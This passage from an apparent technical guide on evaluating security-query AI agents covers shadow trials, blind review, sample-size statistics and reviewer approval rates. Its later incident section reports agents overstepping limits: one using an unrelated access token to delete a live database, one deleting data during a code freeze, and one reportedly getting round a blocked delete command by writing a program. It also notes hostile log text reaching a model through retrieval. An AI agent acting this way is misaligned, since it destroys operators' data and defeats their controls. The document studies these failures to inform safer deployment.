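| The queries run on a read-only copy that receives live data | Whole investigations, including silent errors | Only the copying | The model also reads the returned records, and the team has a second store to protect |
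| The queries run on the live store, and analysts don't see the results | The same, plus real running times and delays to other users | All of it | The model reads the returned records |

The first design is the safest and the only one that suits statements that change a system. The agent writes "disable this account" in a log, and a reviewer later decides whether that would have been right. But the agent never sees a result, so it can't write a second query that depends on the result of the first. Reviewers also have to judge each query by reading it, and the faulty sign-in query with `"Success"` in it looks correct.

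The agent can carry out a whole investigation on a read-only copy. Unlike the isolated copy from the previous stage, this one keeps receiving data from the live system, over a connection that must be one-way. The data usually arrives a little late. If the delay is ten minutes, a query about the last five minutes returns nothing, and the team may blame the agent for a fault in the set-up unless the delay is recorded with every query. The copy is also a poor test of how the agent's queries affect load, because the detection rules don't compete for its capacity.

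Only the third design shows whether the agent slows down other people's work, so the team needs the load limits from the isolated trials in place on the first day. Hiding the results from analysts doesn't reduce the load. It also doesn't protect the data, because the records still reach the model and the shadow log, so the log needs the same access controls as the original store. A detection rule can run in the second or third design. The platform runs it on its normal schedule and writes the matches to a separate table that raises no alerts.

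### The Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019

A query can do a lot of damage even if nobody uses its answer. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, with a web application firewall that checks every request against a set of rules and blocks any that look like attacks. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, explains how a single new rule in a test mode cut off websites around the world. A person wrote the rule, but an agent could easily write one like it.

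The rule targeted cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website run the attacker's code in other visitors' browsers. Engineers released it in "simulate" mode, Cloudflare's version of shadow mode. In this mode, the firewall checks real customer traffic against the rule but blocks nothing, and engineers use the matches to measure the rule's errors. The firewall still has to run the rule to find out whether it matches a request.

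The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The critical part amounted to `.*.*=.*`, which means any characters, any characters again, an equals sign, then any characters. Because the first two parts can both match anything, the software tries different ways to divide the text between them, one after another. Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps to match the text `x=x` and 555 if 20 x's follow the equals sign, and real web requests are often much longer.

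An engineer merged the approved rule at 13:31 UTC. Six minutes later, the test software sent a huge set of requests through the firewall to check that it blocked attacks and let ordinary traffic pass. The rule passed because no test measured its processor use. At 13:42 the release system sent it to the whole network within seconds. The first alarm came three minutes later. Processors handling web traffic rose to nearly 100% use, visitors saw error pages, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the network had lost 80% of its traffic.

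By 14:00 the engineers had traced the problem to the firewall and decided to switch it off everywhere. But they couldn't sign in to their control panel, because the sign-in service ran on the network that had failed, so they had to use a bypass they had rarely practised. They switched off the firewall at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the release. After testing the repair in one city, they turned the firewall back on at 14:52.

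Cloudflare normally released software in stages, first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three canary locations. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks, though this rule wasn't urgent. Engineers had also mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive processor use a few weeks earlier, while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time.

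Graham-Cumming lists 11 causes and seven fixes. Cloudflare had already restored the safeguard and inspected all 3,868 rules by hand when he wrote. The company also planned to:

- measure each rule's performance in the tests,
- switch to regular-expression software with a guaranteed limit on running time,
- release rules in stages, except in an emergency,
- make its control panel reachable when the network is down,
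- update its public status page automatically.

Most of these apply to an agent in the third design. The earlier tests have to measure cost as well as correctness. The agent should start with a few alerts a day, and the team needs a way to stop it even if the data store stops responding.

Switching off a test system can be dangerous too. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was making a change to protect customers from a newly published vulnerability, and its internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the change. Engineers turned the tool off through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, causing about 25 minutes of errors for customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves (Cloudflare, 2025). Later that month, the company prioritised work on containing such mistakes over everything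 else (Cloudflare, 2025). In May 2026, it described the result, a system called Snapstone that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. A SOC should practise turning off shadow mode before doing so on the live system.

### Comparing the agent with analysts

Live alerts have no known correct verdicts, so teams usually compare the agent's verdicts with those of the analysts who handled the same cases. But analysts also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that experienced analysts working under time pressure detect 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. It cites only "SOC operational data", so the figures are rough.

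Agreement with analysts is a poor measure of an agent's accuracy. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 come from real attacks. Analysts who detect 90% of attacks and reject 75% of false alarms would correctly classify 18 attacks and 735 of the 980 harmless alerts. A perfect agent would agree with them on those 753 alerts, or 75.3%. An agent that closed every alert as harmless would agree with them on the 735 harmless alerts and the two attacks they missed, or 73.7%. The two agents' scores differ by less than two percentage points, even though the second detects no attacks. A team that required 95% agreement would reject both.

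*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how human errors affect a system in which analysts make the final decision. The model assumes that analysts are 90% accurate. When they review hardly any alerts, the system acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they review everything, it acts on only 0.7% of harmless events, but also on fewer attacks (88.5%), because the analysts dismiss some that the software found. These figures follow from the model's assumptions rather than from measurements, but they are a good reason to treat an analyst's verdict as evidence to check.

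*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's verdicts with those of analysts on 108 tickets at a large university's SOC. The analysts read the agent's draft before deciding, so this was supervised use. The verdicts matched on 72 tickets. On 29, one side was uncertain and the other wasn't. On the remaining seven, the agent called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign.

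Banstola and colleagues found only one clear error by the agent among the seven contradictions, although scoring by agreement would have given it 67%. In that case, the alert linked to a known piece of malware as background documentation, and the agent reported the malware as though it were on the user's computer. The other six were judgment calls, and five depended on how much weight to give a network address's clean reputation when a rule had flagged its traffic.

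The uncertain verdicts arose instead because the agent lacked local knowledge. It was unsure about 15 alerts from the same rule, which detects a tunnelling service that attackers sometimes use. The analysts closed all 15 as benign because they knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels. None of the agent's tools contained that fact, so the right fix is to tell the agent about the students rather than use a better model, which probably wouldn't have helped.

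In a proper shadow trial, the analysts must not see the agent's output, and the agent must not have access to the analysts' notes. Otherwise, each can copy the other, which raises agreement without making either better.

### When the two investigations diverge

Comparing individual queries is harder than comparing verdicts. Suppose an alert reports repeated failed sign-ins to Ana's account. The analyst looks up Ana's other sign-ins, finds a success from an unfamiliar address, and then checks whether somebody has set her email to forward elsewhere. The agent starts with the network address that the failures came from, finds sign-in attempts from it on 40 accounts, and checks whether any succeeded. Both may be doing good work, but they pursue different questions from the first query on, so scoring the agent query by query against the analyst would mark all of its queries wrong.

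One solution is to compare only the end points, meaning the verdict, the list of affected accounts and the supporting records. Another is to give the agent the analyst's first three queries and their results, ask it for the fourth, and have a reviewer judge whether that is a sensible next step. This makes each step comparable because the agent and the analyst start from the same position. However, the agent always starts from an analyst's work, so a team also needs the end-point comparison to see whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes.

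Analysts can also change the evidence while the agent is still investigating. If an analyst disables ana's account at 10:05, the agent's query at 10:10 will show that the intruder has stopped signing in, and the agent might reasonably conclude that the threat has passed. The agent should therefore start as soon as the alert arrives, and the team should mark any case in which an analyst intervened before the agent finished.

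### Blind review of disagreements

When the verdicts differ, an experienced analyst who had no part in the case should determine which is right, without knowing which came from the agent and which from a colleague. Otherwise, the reviewer's distrust of AI or enthusiasm for the project will bias the decision.

An agent's report is often longer and more uniform than an analyst's, so a reviewer may recognize it even with the names removed. The team should therefore put both verdicts and their evidence into the same short format and show them in random order. The reviewer can run further queries and then chooses one of four answers: the first verdict is right, the second is right, both are wrong, or the evidence doesn't settle it. Cases in the last group count neither for nor against the agent, but the team reports how many there were. If two reviewers judge some of the same cases separately,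 the team can see how often they disagree.

The reviewers should also check a random sample of agreements, because an analyst and an agent searching the same tables can miss the same attack. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 investigations end in disagreement, and reviewers find that the agent was wrong in 20 of them. They also check 100 of the 940 agreements and find one in which both sides were wrong. That suggests about nine such cases among the 940, so the agent probably made about 29 errors, not 20. This estimate is very rough because it depends on one case, but leaving out the agreements would mean assuming that they contain no errors.

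### How many cases a team needs

Suppose an agent has handled *n* cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and a failure in one case doesn't make a failure in another more likely, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

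*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The bounds given earlier for benchmarks and replay come from the same calculation.

Shadow mode can quickly put a tight bound on the false alarm rate because harmless cases are common. A SOC that handles 100 harmless alerts a day has 3,000 after a month. If the agent wrongly escalated none of them, its rate of wrong escalations is probably below 0.1%, provided the cases are independent.

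The next table covers missed attacks. It assumes that the SOC confirms two real attacks a month and that the agent misses none.

| Upper bound on the share of attacks missed | Attacks needed | Time at two a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.2 years |
| 5% | 59 | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 299 | 12.5 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 125 years |

In practice, the team could not establish even the 5% bound, because it would almost certainly replace the model within two and a half years and have to start counting again. The agent in *SIR-Bench* missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%), and a SOC with two attacks a month would need almost 20 years to collect 475.

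If the agent misses one attack, the team needs 93 attacks to get the same 5% bound, which takes nearly four years. Requiring a perfect record also rejects good agents. An agent that misses only 2% of attacks has about a 30% chance of catching all 59. If the team instead uses 181 attacks and allows up to four misses, the bound is still 5%, but the same agent has about a 70% chance of passing.

Numbers like these are realistic only if the team plants attacks, which it can prepare in the same way as for replay. As with replay, the result covers only the kinds of attack planted.

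### Why queries in one investigation aren't independent

An agent may write 20 queries in an investigation, so 100 investigations produce 2,000 queries. But all 20 queries in an investigation come from the same model working on the same alert, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. Most of them will therefore be right or wrong together, depending on whether the agent read the alert correctly at the start. Because of this dependence, putting *n* = 2,000 into the formula doesn't justify claiming an error rate below 0.15%.

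*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares its own system, AIDA, with five other approaches on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. With the other approaches, at least one query returned nothing in between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations, depending on the approach. With AIDA, this happened in only ten, but those ten included four of the seven attacks it missed. AIDA missed 40% of the attacks in that group and 1.4% of the other 215. The empty results may have misled AIDA, or the same difficult cases may have caused both the empty results and the misses.

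Statisticians correct for clustering with a formula for the effective number of cases:

effective cases = total queries / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of queries in each investigation and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.5, the 2,000 queries are worth about 190 independent ones. The bound is then about 1.6%, ten times the figure the team first claimed. A team whose agent made no errors can't estimate *r* at all, so the cautious choice is to count investigations and ignore the number of queries.

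Investigations can also depend on each other. An agent that understands one alert from a broken application will probably understand all the rest. The 15 tunnel alerts at the university likewise had the same cause and the same answer, so a team should count them as close to one case.

The agent has to stay the same during the trial. Banstola and colleagues note that their agent's instructions and model changed while analysts were using it, so their 108 tickets don't all reflect the same version. Such changes are reasonable when a project is developing a tool with its users, but a team that pools cases from different versions can't say which version the bound applies to.

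### Published shadow trials

Published shadow trials of query-writing agents are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and two can change a system. None of the 22 went through a controlled comparison that measured outcomes on a live service. Twelve have evidence from a deployment or a user study, which Zhao and colleagues put in the same grade as shadow trials, but they say such evidence establishes only that people use a system, not that results improved.

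*From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes an example from IT operations, a program that chooses between outside service providers. The program recorded which provider it would have picked while the old system still directed traffic, and operators reviewed its choices before enabling it. The paper gives three representative records. In one, the program agreed with the old system. In the other two, both from incidents, it would have moved traffic to a second provider while the old system kept using a failing one. These records are encouraging, but nobody can calculate an error rate from three selected records, and the program doesn't write queries.

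*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) recommends a shadow pilot of two to four weeks with an operations team, but its evidence comes from one simulated scenario.

Other studies of working systems use weaker comparisons. In *Agentic Observability* (2026), Adobe's agent produced a first diagnosis for 91.6% of alerts, compared with 61.1% for the 72 most recent alerts of the same kind that engineers had handled by hand. The two sets of alerts came from different times, and the percentages don't measure whether the diagnoses were correct. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handled 10,492 incidents. Three engineers who use it rated a random sample of 150 reports, giving average scores of 4.0 to 4.7 out of five for qualities such as clarity and relevance, but nobody independently investigated the same incidents.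 In Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who used a vendor's agent were 22–29% more accurate than those who didn't, but the scenarios were simulated.

A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), makes a similar criticism of a ten-month study of 45 SOC analysts, which measured how often they used a language model but not how accurate their investigations were. Companies may well run shadow trials without publishing the results. But an organisation that wants to know how an agent will perform on its own live data has to run the trial itself.

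### Promotion criteria fixed in advance

The people who judge a shadow trial are often the ones who built the system, and they want it to succeed. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to address this with pre-registration, a practice from experimental science in which researchers write down their criteria and methods before seeing the data.

Wu's program is an observer that reads the daily reports written by a group of LLM agents and looks for false statements that sound convincing, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" that an agent had made up from an error page. Wu had to decide when the observer's verdicts should start to affect quality scores and alert a person. A SOC faces the same decision, although the observer doesn't write queries.

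In tests on stored reports, the observer's fixed rules caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound reports. They caught none of four failures of new kinds. That sample is very small, and rules that on average catch half of such failures would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. But the result gave no reason to expect the rules to catch new kinds of failure.

Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for promotion:

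1. No recurring pattern of false alarms remains unfixed.
2. The observer has made at least one confirmed catch, or has raised no verdicts at all during the shadow period.
3. It costs almost nothing to run on days without verdicts.

In its first run on live data, the observer mistook ordinary star ratings, which about ten sources use, for filler text. Wu fixed this the same day. The observer then raised no verdicts during the official 26-day shadow period, so it met all three conditions, and Wu switched it on in late July 2026. It again raised no verdicts in the 12 days of live use that Wu could count. Precision was therefore zero divided by zero, which the rules required Wu to report as undefined instead of 100%.

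That honesty is the best part of the study, but its criteria had a serious gap. A program that did nothing would have met all three, as would the faulty sign-in query that looked for "Success". The observer also reported nothing when there were errors to find. On 18 August, after the official study had ended, Wu noticed two false labels about sources in a routine report, and none of the observer's rules could have detected them. By 5 October the observer had run for another 56 days without a verdict.

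Deciding the rules in advance did help in other ways. Before switching the observer to live use, Wu tested the switch and found that the program that started the observer never read the setting, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. The same check revealed that automated tests had been adding invented failures to the observer's records about three times a day for roughly two months. Even after the repair, reports on the first live day incorrectly showed verdicts affecting the quality scores. Wu lists ten silent failures of the observer itself, and its normal operation caught none of them.

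Wu writes in the abstract that the rules for analysing the live period were in place before it began, but in the main text dates them to 31 July, five days after the first live day. Wu reports that nobody had read the data by then, which matters more than the date, but a SOC can avoid the doubt by storing its criteria somewhere that records when they were saved. Wu also designed, ran and judged the observer, with Anthropic's Claude as a collaborator, and no outsider checked the labels.

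A SOC that tests the sign-in agent could write down criteria such as these before the first day of shadow mode:

- The agent misses no more than four of 181 planted attacks, which cover at least ten techniques and include some that leave few traces.
- It wrongly escalates no more than an agreed share of harmless cases, and repeated alerts with one cause count once.
- People outside the project judge every disagreement and 100 agreements, without knowing which verdicts are the agent's.
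- No detection rule runs more than a minute late because of the agent's queries.
- A change to the model, the instructions or the tools restarts the count.
- If there are too few cases to decide, the trial continues.

An agent that does nothing fails the first of these. The last prevents the team from treating a quiet month as a success.

Zhao and colleagues recommend returning a promoted agent to shadow mode if it attempts more actions that the evidence doesn't support, or if the telemetry it relies on changes. It would stay there until new replays and a new canary release showed that it works under the changed conditions.

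## Evidence from supervised use and incident reports

In supervised use, analysts act on the agent's answers, its detection rules raise real alerts, and its commands change live systems. The organisation limits the damage the agent can do either by having a person approve each query before it runs or by letting the agent act alone within narrow authority, such as read-only access or permission to restart services on a handful of machines.

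Supervised use is the first stage that shows how well people catch an agent's mistakes, since analysts in a shadow trial must not see its output. It is also the first stage at which a mistake in normal work can do harm. The people involved sometimes publish reports of these incidents, which are a second source of evidence.

### How organisations supervise agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how they keep the agents reliable. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. The agents work in 26 fields, led by technology, banking and corporate services, so most of them don't write security queries.

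Among the deployed systems in the survey, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. To evaluate outputs, 74% use human review, 52% use an LLM judge and 42% use fixed rules. Every interviewed team that uses an LLM judge also has people review the results. Typically, experts check the answers to which the judge assigns low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

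These percentages are based on 60 answers to the question about steps and only 31 to the one about evaluation. Even in a random sample, if 23 of 31 teams used human checks, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events. Pan and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is. Their abstract says that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure by itself shows only that 74% use it.

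The interviews include a few operations agents. One has read-only access to the live system through an interface that hides most of the details, and it writes bug reports for engineers. Another recommends actions that engineers carry out. A third has the same permissions as the person using it. Only one of the 20 agents explores freely, and it does so in an isolated environment where every change must pass automated checks before reaching production.

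A ten-step limit would be awkward for an agent that investigates alerts. The operations agents that Clark and colleagues tested ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before first attempting a repair, so a person would have had to step in once or twice before there was anything to decide. A SOC could instead let the agent search freely within its load limits and require approval for rules and changes.

Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluate their agents without a benchmark. They rely on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of the agent. These teams have to learn from supervised use what a benchmark could have shown them earlier and without risk.

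The study covers only agents that reached at least a pilot, and the projects that failed may have used the same methods. Close supervision is common among these teams, but the study can't show how well it works because it doesn't measure how often the agents made mistakes or how often people caught those mistakes.

### A query builder in daily use

Hahn and colleagues (April 2026) studied supervised use more closely over six months. The 18 participants included analysts, the SOC director and the company's head of information security. Analysts read each query that the researchers' tool drafted and decided whether to run it.

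The company's SIEM vendor released its own AI query builder during the study. It had no access to some of the company's important event logs, so it could only produce queries that resembled those in the vendor's documentation. The first version of the researchers' tool had a similar weakness. They had filled its library with examples from the vendor's website and one query they had written to investigate excessive login failures. Drafts that didn't draw on that query were noticeably worse. Analysts complained about these drafts and about the invented field values. The researchers' tool became more popular after they fixed these problems, although busy analysts were slow to contribute their own example queries.

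The study shows that analysts notice some errors. An invented username is easy to spot when the alert with the real one is open on the same screen. The researchers judged the tool by how useful analysts found it and whether they kept using it, but didn't run a controlled test of how many queries were right. The comparison with the vendor's product is one analyst's remark that the new tool "seems to be better".

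Hahn and colleagues also describe how analysts decided whether to trust a draft. Analysts asked whether they could quickly compare the result with what they expected, whether similar requests gave consistent answers, and whether the tool saved more effort than it took to check. The faulty sign-in query containing `"Success"` could pass all three checks, because it always returns nothing, which is what an analyst expects on a quiet day, and an empty result takes no effort to read.

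The tool's library, which grows as people use it, creates another risk. For each request, the tool retrieves the three most similar documents and passes them to the model. If an analyst approves a query with a silent error and adds it to the library, the error can spread to later drafts. The tool also keeps the logs that analysts paste into it, so hostile text from one log could reach the model again during another investigation. The study reports neither problem, but a team that copies the design should review whatever enters the library.

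The reviewer's experience also matters. One new recruit began investigations with another of the researchers' tools, which drafts an explanation of an incident's cause, and thought it would help train other newcomers. A newcomer probably gains the most from such a draft but is also the least able to tell when it's wrong.

The paper also summarises other field studies. In an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries written by an LLM alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked on the summaries with the model, the summaries could become more readable and consistent, with less effort. Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied a working AI tool that explained its outputs and found that analysts seldom used it and became no more accurate.

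Microsoft published a randomised trial of its Copilot for Security in January 2024, when models were much weaker than today's. Such a trial can show whether analysts do better with an assistant than without one. To show how often analysts catch the assistant's mistakes, it would also have to include mistakes the researchers know about.

### Why a high approval rate is weak evidence

Suppose an analyst reviews every query before it runs and approves 97% of them. It's tempting to conclude that the agent is right about 97% of the time, but the approval rate also depends on the reviewer. Let *e* be the share of the agent's queries that are wrong and *d* the share of wrong queries that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer never rejects a right query, then

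approval rate = 1 − *e* × *d*

Very different combinations give the same result:

| Wrong queries the agent writes | Wrong queries the reviewer catches | Approval rate | Wrong queries run, per 1,000 written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 97% | 30 |
| 30% | 10% | 97% | 270 |

The approval rate also rises when the reviewer stops paying attention. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them properly, which psychologists call automation bias. A long run of good suggestions makes this more tempting, so reviewers may be least careful with the agents that make the fewest mistakes.

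The workload makes careful review even less likely. If an agent handles 100 alerts a day and runs 19 to 28 commands for each, somebody has to approve 1,900 to 2,800 commands a day, which takes about 16 to 23 hours at 30 seconds each. A team with that workload will probably start approving commands in batches or turn off approval.

A silent error like the one in the sign-in query is especially hard to spot by reading the query text. Showing the reviewer how many rows meet each condition helps. For the faulty query, the screen might show 50,000 sign-ins, 50,000 failures and no successes, which most analysts would question at once. The data store must run part of the query to get these counts, so this works best for read-only searches with a limit on load.

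To interpret an approval rate, a team has to measure *d*, which it can do by planting errors, much as it planted attacks in the replay. Someone writes queries with known faults for real requests and mixes them into the approval queue. The faults should resemble the agent's own, such as a wrong filter value, a missing time limit or a filter that wasn't carried over. The software must block the planted queries even if the reviewer approves them, and the team excludes them from the approval rate.

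Suppose the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors and rejects 3% of the agent's real queries, all of which are wrong. Then *d* is about 60% and *e* is about 5%, so 20 of every 1,000 queries are wrong and run anyway. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for *d* is about 36% to 81%. That puts the number of wrong queries that run between 7 and 53 per 1,000. The true number may be higher still, because reviewers who know about the test may take more care than usual.

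Good results under supervision don't justify removing the supervisor. In the same example, 20 wrong queries per 1,000 run with the reviewer in place, but all 50 would run without the reviewer. A clean record from supervised use reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewer, so a team that wants to let the agent work alone needs an estimate of *e*. To get one, it can have an expert recheck a random sample of everything the agent wrote, including the queries the reviewer rejected.

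### A dropped filter

*If Your AI Can’t Prove How It Got There*, an undated post from the company Query, describes a silent error by one of its AI agents. Query sells software that lets such agents search security data. The agent examined more than 600 alerts and concluded that APT28, a hacking group that security firms link to a foreign government, was active on several machines. It recommended immediate escalation and rated its confidence as high.

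The conclusion depended on 53 detections of the group's malware, all of which the source platform had already closed as benign. When the agent extended its search to 30 days, it dropped the filter on the detections' status, so closed detections came back as though they were new. The query ran normally and returned real records, so a reviewer who checked only whether the detections existed would have confirmed the report.

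According to the post, a separate review of the recorded queries and results caught the error before anyone acted on it. The review included a check of whether the detections were still open, using the status field in the saved results. This suggests that a team should save complete results with the query, since a summary such as "53 APT28 detections" would have hidden the mistake.

The case is a vendor's account of its own product. The post credits the company's "agentic loop" in one place and a "structured process" in another, so it's unclear whether a person or a program did the review. It also doesn't report how many investigations the review examined or how many errors it missed.

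A benchmark could have caught this error if its test data had included closed detections that look just like open ones. A replay over old alerts could also have caught it, because the team would have labelled all 53 hits as false alarms.

The post also describes the opposite problem. In another investigation, an agent found a person using an account meant for a program. The agent reported this in three successive assessments, but nobody changed the password or restricted the account. Approval rates don't capture such cases, so a team should also record what people did with each recommendation and how long they took.

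### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small update that crashed customers' Windows computers. Engineers wrote the update without an AI agent, but it contained something very similar to a detection rule, and CrowdStrike released it on evidence that a SOC might easily accept from an agent.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on each protected computer and looks for malicious behaviour. Engineers send it short configuration items so that it can quickly detect new kinds of attack. Each item lists which fields to examine and which text patterns to look for. A field can also hold a wildcard, which matches anything.

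CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of item, introduced in February, whose definition listed 21 fields although the sensor supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for almost five months because every test and the first four live releases had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. One of the items released on 19 July had a specific pattern in that field, which made the sensor try to read the missing value and go past the end of its list. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

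A program called the Content Validator had compared the new items with the written definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. This check had the same limit as the schema checks in benchmarks, which can show that a query matches the documented schema but not that the documentation matches the live system.

In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike gives three reasons for trusting the update: a stress test in March, the validator's checks, and the earlier successful releases. The stress test had used a different item from the one in the update. The four earlier releases were also weak evidence. Even if they had been independent trials, four successes would rule out only failure rates above about 53% at 95% confidence. They weren't independent, because all four left the same field untested, as did the 12 automated test cases.

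CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online. New versions of the sensor itself went first to CrowdStrike's staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration updates skipped those steps, as Cloudflare's firewall rules did in 2019.

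An isolated copy could have caught the fault, because a Windows test machine running the live version of the sensor would have crashed soon after loading the new file. A canary release would have confined the damage to a small group. A replay might well have missed the fault, because software that searches stored records might not have the sensor's bug.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began testing every new item with a specific pattern in each field, and releasing items in stages with a waiting period after each stage. A team whose agent writes queries likewise has to test the exact rule it plans to release, because fifty rules that worked are weak evidence that the 51st will work if it's the first to use a certain field or function.

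### Agents that deleted live data

Some of the clearest accounts of AI agents causing damage come from software development, where agents often have permission to change things. These agents issued commands to live systems in much the same way as agents that write security queries do.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data engineering courses. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reported his case in March, and Grigorev explains it step by step in Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources, and keeps a state file that lists the ones it manages. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in that file, so its effect depends on which state file is in the folder.

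Grigorev was setting up a second project on a new laptop and wanted it to share resources with the first. The agent advised him to keep the projects separate, but he declined. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to create about a hundred, when he expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission checks, so the agent was already creating them while he was still reading the plan. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new resources, to show him the list first and to leave production alone.

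While the agent was cleaning up, Grigorev copied the real state file across in an archive. The agent unpacked it into the working folder without him noticing. Some resources had been slow to delete one by one, so the agent suggested running `terraform destroy` instead. Grigorev agreed because he thought the folder still described only the new resources. The command deleted the live database and the backups attached to it. Amazon's cloud service still had a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to make available.

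Human approval failed here even though Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew what the command did. He approved it because it would have been right a few minutes earlier. He could have caught the mistake if the software had shown him a fresh list of what the command would delete, tied his approval to that list, and required new approval if the list changed. An approval screen for a query-writing agent should likewise show which accounts or records a command will affect, because the reviewer can't work that out from the command alone.

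Grigorev doesn't blame the agent for carrying out a command he had approved. He has since turned on deletion protection, put the new project in a separate Terraform project and set up nightly backups that don't depend on the database. He doubts that filtering individual commands would help, and recalls a social media post about an agent that got around a blocked delete command by writing a program to do the same thing. He recommends that agents have no route to production.

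On 24 April 2026, a coding agent whose task involved only a test system deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a problem with a password or key in the test system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the live volume and its backups in nine seconds.

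Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. He writes that all of Railway's tokens have unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He describes narrower tokens, including some limited to one project or environment, but acknowledges that the company didn't make the choice of tokens clear. On both accounts, the token had far more authority than its purpose required.

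Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, and Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered all the data.

Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. An LLM writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it may not reflect what led to the deletion. The recorded command, which Crane and Abdelwahab both quote, is much better evidence.

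Trials in an isolated copy could have revealed this danger, but not if testers had only signed in as the agent and tried forbidden actions, because the agent used a token that wasn't its own. Testers also have to search every file the agent can read for passwords and tokens, and find out what each one can do.

Three other cases are less well documented, but each points to a check that an isolated copy makes possible:

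- In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports, from the posts of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that this happened during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Testers could have turned on the freeze in a copy and tried to delete a table with the agent's account.
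- In December 2025, Amazon's cloud service had an interruption in a tool that helps customers track their costs. As Reuters relates, the *Financial Times* reported that it lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and adds that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. Both accounts may be true, since a bad decision does damage only if the access settings allow it. Testing what the role could do would have exposed the problem.
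- In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his files while it was cleaning up a test copy. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the copy contained 614 folders that were really links to other locations, and the agent followed them into the live files. The developer had told it to leave the originals alone. The post has since disappeared, so the details are hard to confirm. A search for links leading out of the copy, before the agent started, would have found them.

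In the Grigorev, PocketOS and Reddit cases, written instructions to the agent should have prevented the damage, but the agent still had the access it needed to cause it.

### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Incident reports show that a failure is possible and how it can happen. They can't show how often it happens, because calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times nothing went wrong. For example, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but the failure rate would be far higher if those cases came from 10,000 tasks than if they came from ten billion.

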